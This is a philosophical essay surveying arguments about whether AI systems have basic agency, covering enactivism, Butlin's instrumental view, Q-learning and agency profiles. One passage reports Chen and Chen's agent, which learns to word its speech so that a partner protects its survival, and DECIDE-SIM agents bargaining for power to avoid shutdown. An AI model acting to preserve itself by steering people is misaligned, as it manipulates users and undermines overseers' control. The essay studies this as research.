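Formosa and colleagues' conditions for basic agency are interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, which they take from Floridi and Sanders. They add requirements to these conditions, such as sensorimotor coordination for interactivity. Floridi and Sanders wanted criteria that software could meet, and even the matchbox machine Menace meets them at one level of description. Formosa and colleagues later acknowledge that Floridi and Sanders would extend moral agency to artificial systems, but they do not apply this point to their own verdict on basic agency.

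They also cite Floridi's description of language models as "agency without intelligence" in support of their conclusion, although the phrase means that these models have agency but lack intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros read it that way, and because they also deny that ChatGPT is an agent, they treat Floridi as an opponent whose notion of agency is too liberal.

Dennett's account also fails to support the case that current AI systems fall short. Formosa and colleagues attribute to him the view that an agent pursues "self-defined objectives", and they say that from his intentional stance the goals of machine-learning systems are more apparent than real. But a system can have goals under the intentional stance regardless of who defined them. If we can predict a Go program's moves well by attributing to it the goal of winning, then it has that goal in the only sense Dennett's standard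 recognises.

The borrowed criteria therefore don't support the verdict, so it has to rest on the enactive approach. Formosa and colleagues introduce this approach near the end, saying it "highlights this gap further".

### ChatGPT and the enactive conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros give the enactive case in much more detail. Barandiaran was lead author of *Defining Agency*, and their 2024 paper applies its three conditions to ChatGPT.

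Many philosophers of mind hold that thinking consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world. For example, someone who reads that it will rain and knows what umbrellas are for will take an umbrella. A language model can make the same inference and tell its user to take one. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that, on this view, it is difficult to deny that such models are agents. They reject the view because it treats any suitable output as an action.

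**Individuality.** ChatGPT depends on people and other machines to sustain it. It is also hard to say what the agent would be. The input text becomes a grid of numbers that changes step by step, the network is a fixed set of operations on those numbers, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT lacks normativity, meaning standards of success of its own. ChatGPT does not risk falling apart if it answers badly. Its standard of success is the loss function, a measure of error that training reduces, which they regard as wholly external to the system's workings. They see a symptom of this lack in ChatGPT's tendency to repeat unproductive answers and to find its mistakes only when asked to look for them.

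That symptom is now weaker evidence. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, describes reasoning models that produce several solutions and select among them before answering, although he denies that this is deliberation. But the main point holds, because a system could check its work flawlessly and still have nothing at stake in getting it right.

**Interactional asymmetry.** Barandiaran and Almendros describe a plain chatbot as reactive, since a prompt starts its computation, which then rolls downhill to the next output. But each token it produces becomes part of its next input, and they concede that, with the right additions, a model can partly escape its reactive nature by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through. The additions they list are extended memory, planning, evaluation of its own output, tools, and interaction with other models. They compare a bare model to Leonard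 Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories but recovers some of his agency by leaving himself notes and photographs.

This concession applies to more systems today than it did in 2024, when Barandiaran and Almendros thought it too early to say whether such systems could even pass for agents. They worried that errors would build up without a person involved, so that a system making a cake might leave a mix of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. Later systems handle long tasks much better, which weakens the worry about performance. But better performance doesn't show that these systems meet the conditions of individuality and normativity, and Barandiaran and Almendros require all three conditions.

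Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish operations from actions to describe what ChatGPT does if it doesn't act. An operation is a sequence of events, defined from outside, that we can interpret as leading to some end state, whereas an action is defined by the agent that performs it. When a calculator and a student both work out 17 × 6, the calculator carries out an operation and the student performs an action. The two have in common what Barandiaran and Almendros call a task. On this account, ChatGPT is an automaton that can hold a conversation, a "library-that-talks". Its text has the structure of purposeful writing because it learned from text written by people with purposes.

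The vocabulary is useful because it lets us say that a model has completed a task without implying that it acted. But it provides no new evidence against machine agency. Whether an output is an action depends on whether the system is an agent, and we have to use the three conditions to settle that first.

Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of machine agency, because they hold that habits can sustain themselves as a metabolism does. Using themselves as an example, they say that a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is acting partly to remain the philosopher she is. A machine might be similar if its ways of behaving survived only through use. ChatGPT doesn't meet this condition, because its weights would be unchanged after a year without conversations.

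### Whether agency is computational

Jaeger's argument applies to all software, not only ChatGPT. He says that algorithms operate in a "small world", where the program, the data and the computing environment define every problem in advance. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and where they must first work out what matters. Jaeger and colleagues call this ability relevance realization and say that even bacteria have it. They conclude that no algorithm can fully capture it, and that agency is therefore not computational.

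Part of their support comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He borrowed Aristotle's notion of an efficient cause, which is whatever makes a thing, as a sculptor makes a statue. In a cell, enzymes play this role for chemical products, but the cell must also make its enzymes. Rosen argued that a living system contains the efficient causes of all its own working parts, a property he called closure to efficient causation. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) gives the idea in three equations:

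B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = β(f)

Here f is the metabolism that turns raw materials A into products B. The repair process Φ makes f from B, and β makes Φ from f. To avoid needing an endless series of further processes to make β, Rosen set β = B, so that the products of metabolism do β's job. He argued that no algorithmic model can fully capture such a circular system, and Jaeger and colleagues compare this result to Gödel's incompleteness proof.

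Several writers dispute Rosen's claim. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, wrote Rosen's circle in lambda-calculus. This is a formal language in which functions can take functions as inputs, and it is a standard definition of what computers can compute. *An expression of closure to efficient causation in terms of lambda-calculus* concludes that simulating closure raises no problem of principle. *Closing the Loop* (2024) defends a narrower version of Rosen's claim. It points out that he never used the word "computable" in his best-known book, and interprets his reasoning as being about the difficulty of capturing self-reference in models that compute one step at a time.

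Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, raises a different objection. Rosen's argument assumes that one can model a living system without reference to time or to its material, and Korbak says that enactivists cannot accept either assumption. This is awkward for anyone who wants to combine Rosen's work with the enactive approach, as Jaeger and colleagues do when they ground agency in both Rosen's closure and a body's continuous struggle against decay.

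Settling whether a program can perfectly simulate a cell would not settle whether machines can be agents. A program that solves Rosen's equations still makes no enzymes. And if no program could simulate a cell perfectly, that would not show that acting toward goals requires everything a cell does. Jaeger has a better argument, which does not depend on Rosen. Engineers deliberately separate software from hardware so that a program can run on any suitable computer. An ordinary program therefore does not build or repair the computer it runs on, whereas a cell makes its own parts. This argument applies to both chatbots and AI agents, but it does not rule out every artificial agent. Jaeger himself predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

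### Whether evolution imposes goals too

An obvious reply to all these authors is that a bacterium did not choose its goals either. Natural selection favoured ancestors that swam toward sugar, and the bacterium inherited the tendency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, who may be a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature.

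Jaeger answers that the organism's basic goal is to continue existing, and that nobody gave it that goal. Evolution has no purposes, so it can't assign any. That is true, but the answer makes agency depend on whether anyone had intentions when the organism originated, which gives odd results. Suppose a chemist assembled an exact copy of *E. coli* because she wanted a living sugar detector. The copy would have a designer with a purpose, but it would metabolise, swim and starve exactly as the original does. If the original is an agent, it is hard to deny that the copy is too.

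The enactive answer fits this example better because it depends on the present, not on history. Sugar is good for both cells because each will fall apart without it. By this standard, an AI system falls short because, as with the thermostat, failure has no consequences for it. The origin of its goals does not matter. Step 2 in the argument of Formosa and colleagues should therefore be that AI systems have no stake in their objectives.

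In discussing reflective agency, Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people shaped by an oppressive upbringing, since both have values that came from outside and that they cannot critically revise. Such a person may fall short of reflective agency, but she still finds food and avoids danger, so values imposed by others do not take away basic agency.

Another natural objection is that a bacterium is a mechanism. Formosa and colleagues contrast agents with "mere automata" that run through predefined routines, but Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe a bacterium's swimming as an "evolved automatism" with few alternative courses and little flexibility. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives the standard reply that every part of an organism is a mechanism and only the organisation of the whole is not. It holds that closure is all or nothing, so adding components to a machine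 never produces it, just as a chain of short straight lines never becomes a curve, however closely it follows one.

If agency depends on the organisation of the whole system, the reply applies to AI as well. Critics then can't rule out agency in a language model just because it consists of matrix multiplications or "only" predicts text. They have to show that the whole system lacks the right organisation, and the enactive conditions at least give them criteria for this.

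### Machines with something to lose

The enactive case now depends on precariousness. Jaeger and colleagues say that a system has no reason to act unless it can perish or at least suffer damage. But an immortal gardener who cared about her roses would seem to have reasons to water them. An enactivist could reply that her life as a gardener is still precarious even if her body isn't, since it would end if she stopped gardening. That reply seems right, but it weakens the link between agency and death and makes it easier for a machine to qualify as an agent.

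In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026), the latter a founder of reinforcement learning, consider whether existing AI systems can evaluate their own behaviour and, separately, whether the standards they use are their own. A supervised learner meets neither condition, because people supply the correct answers. A control system such as a thermostat can register how far it is from its target at each moment. A reinforcement learner can judge a whole course of behaviour by its results, but someone else wrote its reward function. Some researchers have built systems that reward themselves for learning to predict or control their surroundings, which Rafiee and Sutton count as progress but not as full autonomy. They end by asking what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, which might involve its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned.

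Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, try to build an artificial system with the missing property, precariousness. They call a system precarious if the conditions it needs to keep functioning can deteriorate or fail, if its own behaviour partly determines whether they do, and if changes in its prospects affect its later behaviour. Their Embodied Mortal Agent has a simulated body with a state of health and an estimate of its remaining life. It learns how different ways of speaking affect a partner's willingness to protect it, and it chooses its words based on how the partner's response would affect its survival. In their experiments, the agent's choice of words depended on its body and its history with particular partners. When the experimenters reset the body between encounters, the agent's words still influenced the partner but no longer affected how long the agent would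 last.

Chen and Chen test for linguistic agency, which is more demanding than basic agency because it requires a body and participation in language as well as precariousness. By their criteria, a plain chatbot has none of the three, and a personal assistant that remembers its user has only participation in language. They find all three in six existing systems. In one of these, DECIDE-SIM, four language-model agents share a simulated environment and lose power every turn. The agents can negotiate for transfers of power, and an agent whose power reaches zero shuts down permanently.

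This would probably not satisfy an enactivist. A bacterium dies without food because its parts decay unless its metabolism replaces them. In DECIDE-SIM, an agent shuts down at zero power only because a programmer wrote that rule. Deleting the rule would make the agent immortal without changing how it thinks or moves, and the language model behind it survives the shutdown anyway. The agent's precariousness is external, just as a reward function is. Another of the six systems, alem, is an even weaker case, because an agent that runs out of health only has to wait for another agent to revive it.

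But the experiments do show that a machine's behaviour can depend on its prospects of continuing to exist, so a sceptic can no longer treat this dependence as unique to living things. The sceptic can still require that the risk of ceasing to exist arise from how the system is made. A battery-powered robot partly meets this requirement, since a flat battery stops it, but its parts stay intact and anyone can recharge it. A robot would meet it much more fully if its parts wore out and it had to find materials and rebuild them to keep working. It would then be difficult to deny that the robot met the enactive standard merely because engineers had built it.

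### Which premises will last

The arguments against AI agency differ in how many systems they cover. Keshet's depends on a particular architecture. He argues that language models cannot be morally responsible because their outputs, like a thermometer reading, have meaning only through people's interpretation, and because sampling from a probability distribution is not choosing. He extends this to multimodal and reasoning models, but he describes training as predicting human-written text without any sampling, which omits reinforcement learning, where a model is trained on its own outputs. Moral responsibility is also a much higher bar than basic agency, and one that a bacterium would not meet.

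The table sorts the grounds for denying basic agency by how far they extend.

| Ground for denying agency | Plain chatbot of 2023–24 | AI agent with tools and memory | Any ordinary software | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing until someone prompts it | Applies | Applies at the start of a task, less afterwards | Does not always apply | Does not apply |
| Its mechanism stays the same during use | Applies | Usually applies | Does not always apply | Largely applies |
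| Cannot sense or affect anything outside a conversation | Applies | Does not apply | Does not always apply | Does not apply |
| Its basic goals came from outside | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies, if evolution counts |
| Does not make or repair itself | Applies | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |

Only the last ground, the lack of self-maintenance, excludes all ordinary software without also excluding the bacterium. Someone who accepts Floridi's or Dennett's standard has the least reason to care about this ground. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, for example, argues that some reinforcement learners already qualify as agents even though they do not maintain themselves.

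### Language models as parts of an agent

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil take a middle position. They want a threshold that humans and higher animals pass, but they leave out life and consciousness so as not to exclude machines in advance. In their model, an agent is a system that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with things and learn to use them differently), and its environment. The agent's actions change these factors, and in the process it forms new goals in addition to those it began with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may start trying to crack open other things.

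Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judge that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but they find the features those models lacked in two existing systems. The first is a simulated town by Park and colleagues in which each character, run by ChatGPT, stores its experiences, reflects on them and makes daily plans. When the experimenters prompted one character to hold a Valentine's party, she invited others, and some changed their plans to attend. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could call these characters genuine agents inside the simulation, although Park and colleagues make no such claim. The second is Coscientist, in which GPT-4 searches the web, reads documentation, runs code and directs laboratory equipment to carry out chemical reactions. It acts on the real world, but it has a fixed set of tools and keeps no memory from one experiment to the next.

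Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose combining the two, so that a system with Coscientist's access to the world would also have its own history and could learn to use new tools or write them. The language model would then be one component of the agent. Barandiaran and Almendros raised the difficulty of finding an individual in a network that processes whatever input anyone gives it. The combination avoids this difficulty because two systems could share a model and still have different histories. It does not make either system self-maintaining, but the threshold does not require that.

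Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's verdict that the language models of 2024 were not agents gives Formosa and colleagues less support than it may seem to. In a footnote, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but lack the kind of autonomy their model describes, because a cell's reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is rather than on what it has learned as an individual. A bacterium therefore fails their test along with ChatGPT, so one can accept their verdict on language models without thinking that a bacterium does any better.

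## The case that some narrow systems already qualify

A bacterium fails van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's test because it learns so little as an individual. The main argument that some machines are already agents also depends on learning. It starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only learning can make thought govern behaviour in the right way.

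Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some, they taste good, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. For pecking to be an action, three things must be true:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment, here the presence of red pellets.
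2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B, here pecking, when it is in an R state.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

If R had not correlated with red pellets, pecking in that state would not have brought food, and the connection would not have formed. Dretske concludes that R has come to represent red pellets, meaning that the bird thinks there are pellets in front of it. This thought causes the pecking because of what it is about.

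A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heater, but an engineer made the connection. In the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, the connection came from evolution. For Dretske, neither one acts, because neither learned its connection. Dennett objected that it is unclear why evolution or design could not do what learning does. Butlin replies that plants and simple devices would then be agents. He admits that this reply is unsatisfying and suggests that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into making it, but otherwise he grants Dretske's learning requirement without further argument.

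Dretske thought genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because he believed that nothing artificial could be a product of learning. But neural networks are both artificial and products of learning, and Butlin argues that Dretske's theory counts too many of them as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, a pattern of activity inside the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Training preserves the connections from this pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has the function of classifying pictures, but having a function isn't enough for agency, since a heart has one and is not an agent.

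### Butlin's instrumental view

Nothing AlexNet produces makes any difference to what it faces next. Butlin builds his own account on this. An entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It responds to different inputs with different outputs, at least in some cases, and it came to do so through a process that involves learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. Information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence the process, and the process must work to promote a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

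DQN, the Atari player, meets both conditions. It learns which joystick movements to make in response to which screens, and its moves affect which screens come next. Some moves earn no points but are needed to reach a position where many points are available, so a program that learned only which moves earn points immediately would play badly.

AlexNet meets only the first condition. Its labels don't affect which picture comes next, and Butlin adds that it would still fail if they did, because its learning algorithm compares each label with the correct one and doesn't take the next picture into account.

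On the instrumental view, an entity's learning must be what selects its useful outputs, so an entity could both learn and produce instrumental outputs and still fall short. For example, a programmer could give a robot efficient directions through one particular maze. The robot's turns would be useful for what comes later, but learning would have played no part in selecting them.

### Q-learning in numbers

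DQN learns by a method called Q-learning, and a very small game is enough to show how it works. In state 1 the program can take 2 points, which ends the game, or go on, which pays nothing and leads to state 2. In state 2 the only action is to collect 10 points, which also ends the game. For each action a in each state s, the program stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow. After every action it updates the estimate:

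Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward the system has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, or 0 if the game is over. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α determines how far each update moves the estimate. In this example, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and all the estimates start at 0.

The first time the program takes the 2 points, its estimate for doing so rises to 0.5 × 2 = 1. The first time it tries the longer route, going on earns nothing and leads to a state whose action still has an estimate of 0, so the estimate for going on stays at 0. Collecting the 10 points then raises the estimate for collecting to 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the second pass, the update for going on is

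0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

| | Take 2 points | Go on | Collect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one pass along each route | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| After two passes | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After three passes | 1.75 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| In the long run | 2 | 9 | 10 |

After two passes, the estimate for going on has risen to 2.25, which is more than the estimate for taking the points can ever reach. Going on has never earned a point itself, and its estimate rose only because it leads to a state where 10 points are available.

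We can check this by setting the discount to 0, so that only immediate reward counts. The estimate for going on then stays at 0, and the program settles on taking the 2 points. The later reward therefore explains why the program goes on when the discount is above 0. A supervised learner could also end up going on, but only if someone labelled that as the correct answer.

The program also has to explore. After one pass along each route, the estimates in state 1 are 1 and 0, so a program that always chose the higher number would take the 2 points every time and never learn that the other route earns more.

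The program does all this without any idea of the future. It stores three numbers, none of which records that going on leads to state 2, whereas a person who skips a snack to leave room for dinner can picture the dinner. The program "acts for later effects" only in the sense that such effects explain how it came to behave as it does. Butlin considers this enough for the lowest grade of agency.

Other forms of reinforcement learning reach the same result differently. R-Max learns tables of what follows each action and the reward for each state, then works out the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps. Monte Carlo control plays many complete games and averages the total reward that came after each action. Butlin counts both as sufficient for agency, and in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) goes further, arguing that systems that search forward with a model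 of their environment are capable of something one may reasonably call action for reasons.

Learning from reward does not always make a program an agent. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a program has to find out which of several slot machine levers pays best. Pulling one lever doesn't change what the others will pay, so the program has no later effects to exploit, and Butlin says such programs are generally not agents. The same would apply to an image classifier retrained with rewards for correct labels.

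### Hard cases

Suppose we record what a trained DQN does on every screen and use the record to train a second network by supervised learning, so that it plays exactly as DQN does. Butlin denies that this second network is an agent. It was trained only to match the recorded moves, and it would have copied useless moves just as accurately. In a sense it does make its moves for their later effects, but only because those effects explain why DQN made the moves it was trained on.

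Butlin thinks a system that stops learning is a different case. Engineers often train a game-playing program to a certain level and then freeze it. Butlin prefers to begin with actions, which are outputs with the right kind of causal history, so on his account the program gradually becomes an agent as it learns and remains one after it is frozen. If agents were instead defined by the capacity to learn from consequences, the program would be an agent before it had learned anything and would cease to be one when frozen. Butlin's approach also seems right about people, since someone who can no longer form lasting memories can still perform actions such as making tea.

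The causal definition in Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* uses a different test, which is whether a system would adapt its behavior if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse that chooses where to go in order to get cheese. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting its decision to where the cheese was likely to be. If the 10 points in the small game were reduced to 1, a program that was still learning would go back to taking the 2 points, but the mimic and a frozen program would both keep going on. Unless we count the training process as part of the system, this test puts the frozen program in the same class as the mimic.

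A planner that never learns is a harder case for the instrumental view. Satellite navigation can have a complete map from the start and compute the best route through it. It looks much further ahead than DQN, but Butlin excludes planners because their model of the environment came from a programmer. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) would probably include them, since it treats the ability to model what would result from one's actions as the essential property of an agent. If a programmer filled in R-Max's tables by hand with the numbers it would have learned, it would choose the same actions by the same calculation, but on Butlin's account it would no longer be an agent. This verdict depends entirely on the learning requirement, which is the part of Dretske's theory that Butlin defends least.

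A language model trained only on prediction, such as GPT-3, is trained in a similar way to AlexNet. The text supplies the correct next word, and the model's guess doesn't affect which word comes after that. When the model is used, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so it would help to choose words for what they make possible later. Butlin argues that the model can't have learned to do this because its training never rewarded it. The LessWrong post *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* argues similarly that agents take intermediate steps they don't value in themselves, while for a pure predictor the action is the goal.

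Some translation systems compare several complete sentences before committing to one. Butlin doesn't count this as planning, because the whole sentence is the output and the system doesn't choose it for its effect on later inputs. A model trained only to predict text imitates human writing on a huge scale, reproducing words that people often chose for their later effects.

The bacterium is also an awkward case. Butlin leaves biological examples for later work, but he says it would count in favour of his view if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not. An individual bacterium adjusts to sugar by a fixed mechanism, so it probably fails his first condition, which DQN passes. Formosa and colleagues conclude the reverse. Anyone who thinks a bacterium clearly has basic agency will therefore say that the instrumental view describes a somewhat higher grade of agency,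 but may still accept that DQN has reached it.

### Language models trained by reward

In 2022 Butlin mentioned one language model refined by reinforcement learning, InstructGPT, without saying whether it was an agent. But his conditions clearly imply that a model trained this way on tasks with many steps would be an agent.

Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program. It runs the tests, reads the error message, opens a file, changes a line and runs the tests again, and it receives a reward only if they pass at the end. The first test run repairs nothing, but training strengthens the habit of doing it because the error message makes the repair possible, just as going on in the small game leads to the state with 10 points. The model meets both conditions because its outputs affect its later inputs and its training promotes reward over the whole episode.

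This doesn't make everything the model does an action. On the instrumental view, an output must have the right history to count as one, and a model of this kind also learns much of its behavior simply through prediction. It may have learned to run the tests because doing so led to reward, and to write a polite comment above the repaired line because programmers write such comments. It would be difficult to tell from the output alone which behavior was learned in which way.

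Butlin has since drawn a closely related conclusion in *The agency in language agents*. "Language agents" is his term for language models combined with other components for interacting with an environment. The abstract on PhilPeople raises the worry that they may not be agents, since they choose their outputs by querying a language model. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, the paper responds by asking whether a system can produce outputs explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning that it modifies itself in response to information about its goals.

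By this criterion, a chatbot without fine-tuning is a borderline case, a softer verdict than the one from 2022. It qualifies if it learns systematically enough from the text in its context. A chatbot such as ChatGPT qualifies with a reservation. Reinforcement learning has made it sensitive to how each token helps with later ones, but the training covered single prompts rather than whole conversations. The characters in Park and colleagues' simulated town qualify because their memories, reflections and lists of goals let them learn which actions are useful. The clearest case is Reflexion, in which a language model evaluates its own attempts and uses what it finds in later ones.

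None of these is a model trained by reward on long tasks with tools. But a criterion that counts ChatGPT as an agent because of what it learned within single answers can hardly exclude a model that learned from whole episodes. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada makes the more general claim that reinforcement-learning algorithms are the basis for agency in artificial systems.

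Perrier and Bennett (2025) object in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that developers wrongly presume language model agents can keep to coherent goals and adapt across contexts. These systems inherit the faults of the language models inside them, such as inventing facts and letting users get around their restrictions. Those faults are good reasons not to rely on the systems but weaker reasons to deny them basic agency. Basic agency does not require consistency across every situation, since a rat that runs one maze well and panics in another is still acting in both.

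Whether a system has desires is a question about more than basic agency. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that language agents have beliefs and desires and plan on the basis of them. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin grants that many of these systems are agents but doubts that they have desires. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on radios but sees no value in doing so. A goal that a designer has written into a file could be just as isolated from the rest of the system.

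Experiments on what models prefer can't easily settle whether they are agents in this sense. *Utility Engineering* (2025) constructed 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. One starting state might lead to the good outcome 70 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The paper tested whether a model's preferences among the states fitted a function that assigns each state a value based on the outcomes it leads to. The fit improved as models became more capable, which the paper took as a sign that models value some outcomes instrumentally. But a model that had only learned to predict what people write would probably show the same pattern, because people prefer the 70 percent chance. To judge whether a model is an agent on the instrumental view, we would need to know how its preference arose.

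### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi counts language models as agents without considering how they learn. In a 2023 article on ChatGPT, he argued that they are "agency without intelligence" because they can act successfully without understanding or reflecting on anything. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a Moritz College of Law notice for one of his lectures, draws the practical conclusion that we should stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are.

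Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, rejects both halves of the phrase. She disputes "without intelligence" because ChatGPT does not produce meaningful text on its own. A user has to write a suitable prompt, check the result and correct it, and the user understands what the text is for. Following the philosopher Sven Nyholm, she treats the person and the program together as a collaborative agent supervised by the person, and argues that this agent as a whole is not without intelligence.

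This description fitted a chatbot in 2023 better than it fits an AI agent that works for hours on one instruction. The instruction still comes from someone who understands it, but no person guides each step. The description also gives little reason to think the program lacks agency, because a new employee who needs clear instructions and has her work checked is also collaborating, and she still acts.

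Van Lier argues that Floridi uses the word "agency" too broadly, since the definition he and Sanders begin with includes earthquakes. She objects that the word then adds nothing to "cause" or "force", and that all the information comes from adjectives such as "moral" or "intelligence-free". This is a little unfair, because Floridi and Sanders go on to add their three criteria. But those don't involve goals either, so a weaker form of her objection still holds. Floridi can say that a language model responds, changes and has effects, but not that it does one thing in order to achieve another, which is what the instrumental view adds.

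Van Lier prefers to ask what is "up to" a system, the idea she later developed with Muñoz-Gil. She borrows the phrase "indeterminate determinability" from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. For example, a friend's behaviour follows patterns we can learn, but the friend can always depart from them. Language models seem to fit this description, because they calculate probabilities for the next word and then choose partly at random. Van Lier doesn't regard this as decisive and leaves the verdict open. She asks whether the predictable patterns belong to the model or to the people it imitates, and whether something that can't decline to answer has a choice about how to respond.

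### Profiles of agency

Some philosophers prefer to describe the respects in which a system is an agent. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) uses five dimensions. Fairly simple systems can reach the lowest level of the first four. The summary below draws on his remarks about particular cases.

| Dimension | Lowest level | Bacterium | Game-player trained by reward | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
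| Goal-directedness | It helps us to predict the system if we attribute goals to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour | Yes | Yes | No, it waits for a prompt |
| Efficacy | Affects the world without someone else's mediation | Yes | Low, since its world is virtual | No |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | No | Yes | Severely limited over long periods |

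The fifth dimension is intentionality, the ability to act for reasons. Dung requires much more for this than Butlin does. He thinks that searching forward with a model of the environment shows only an advanced form of goal-directedness. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a less sophisticated system could also act for reasons.

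The bacterium does better than the game-player on efficacy but worse on planning. Formosa and colleagues rank the bacterium higher because they give most weight to the things it does well, while Butlin ranks the game-player higher because Butlin gives most weight to planning. They could agree on every fact in the table and still rank the two differently.

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook rates a video recommendation system on eight dimensions. The system is trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the time people spend watching. He rates it highly for pursuing its goal and for the coordination of its parts, fairly well for learning, poorly for starting anything unprompted, and very poorly for reflection and embodiment. He concludes that its profile differs in shape from that of a bacterium, a human or an industrial robot, though he stresses that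 his ratings are rough estimates. The system does nothing except choose videos, but it can learn to recommend one now because of what it will lead the viewer to watch later.

A profile still needs a lower limit if we want to know whether something is an agent at all. Dung sets it at the lowest level of goal-directedness, which he takes from Dennett. Chess engines pass, and so does a language model trained only on prediction, because it is useful to treat such a model as aiming at accurate prediction. Butlin, by contrast, excludes that model. Dung's limit has the same weakness as Dennett's standard. It excludes a pocket calculator, because attributing a goal to it adds nothing, but the thermostat remains a doubtful case.

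### Whether an imposed reward can give a system goals

Critics can accept everything about how DQN learns and still deny that it has goals, because the researchers chose the score as its reward. If they had rewarded it for losing, it would have learned to lose just as readily.

Butlin answers that learning can create goals in much the way that natural selection creates functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped animals reproduce. Similarly, a network's connections can have functions because training preserved them for their effects. The parts of AlexNet have functions of this kind too, but goals belong to whole systems and arise only where a system learns from the effects of its outputs over episodes of interaction. This account applies regardless of who set up the feedback.

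Animals give some support to the view that an agent need not choose its own goals. The bird had no say in what would taste good to it. A dog's trainers decide what it has to do to get treats, and the dog still acts when it fetches a ball. But the dog wanted treats before training, whereas before DQN was trained there was no agent to want points. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a 2026 set of slides on whether AI systems could feel anything, describes how reward works in a simple network. The reward changes the weights after the network has produced its output, so it doesn't affect how the network processed the input. It is therefore misleading to say that such a network wants reward. Training has given it a tendency to do what leads to reward, and the question is whether this tendency should count as a goal.

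Enactivists would say that it doesn't, because losing does the program no harm. The same slides include a reply to a similar objection about feelings, which is that animals have good and bad experiences connected with reproduction, even though reproduction does not help keep them alive. The same reply applies to agency. A Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn and then dies, and it would be odd to deny that it was acting just because spawning did not help it survive. An enactivist can answer that the salmon is still a living thing that had to sustain itself long enough to spawn. But that answer makes being alive a separate requirement instead of connecting the goal itself with survival, and the enactivist then has to explain why having a goal requires being alive.

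Crook notes that the objective a system receives may differ from what its developers intended, but this is weak support for the claim that the goal belongs to the system. A badly calibrated thermostat may hold a room at 17 degrees when the householder wanted 20, and this does not make 17 degrees the thermostat's own goal.

The objection about imposed reward is therefore strongest for those who already think an agent needs a stake in the outcome. If basic agency requires only acting toward a goal and adjusting to what happens, a system can have it regardless of where its reward comes from.

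### Whether history should matter

The instrumental view's reliance on the past is a bigger problem. If the mimic's training happened to produce exactly the same weights as DQN's, the two programs would be internally identical and would respond in the same way to every possible screen. Butlin would still have to say that only one of them acts.

Butlin accepts this kind of consequence. In a well-known thought experiment, Swampman, a perfect replica of an adult human, emerges by chance from a swamp. Butlin thinks Swampman would not immediately be an agent, because it has learned nothing. He argues that an account based only on what happens at the moment of action could not easily distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. In his view, they differ in why each came to respond as it does.

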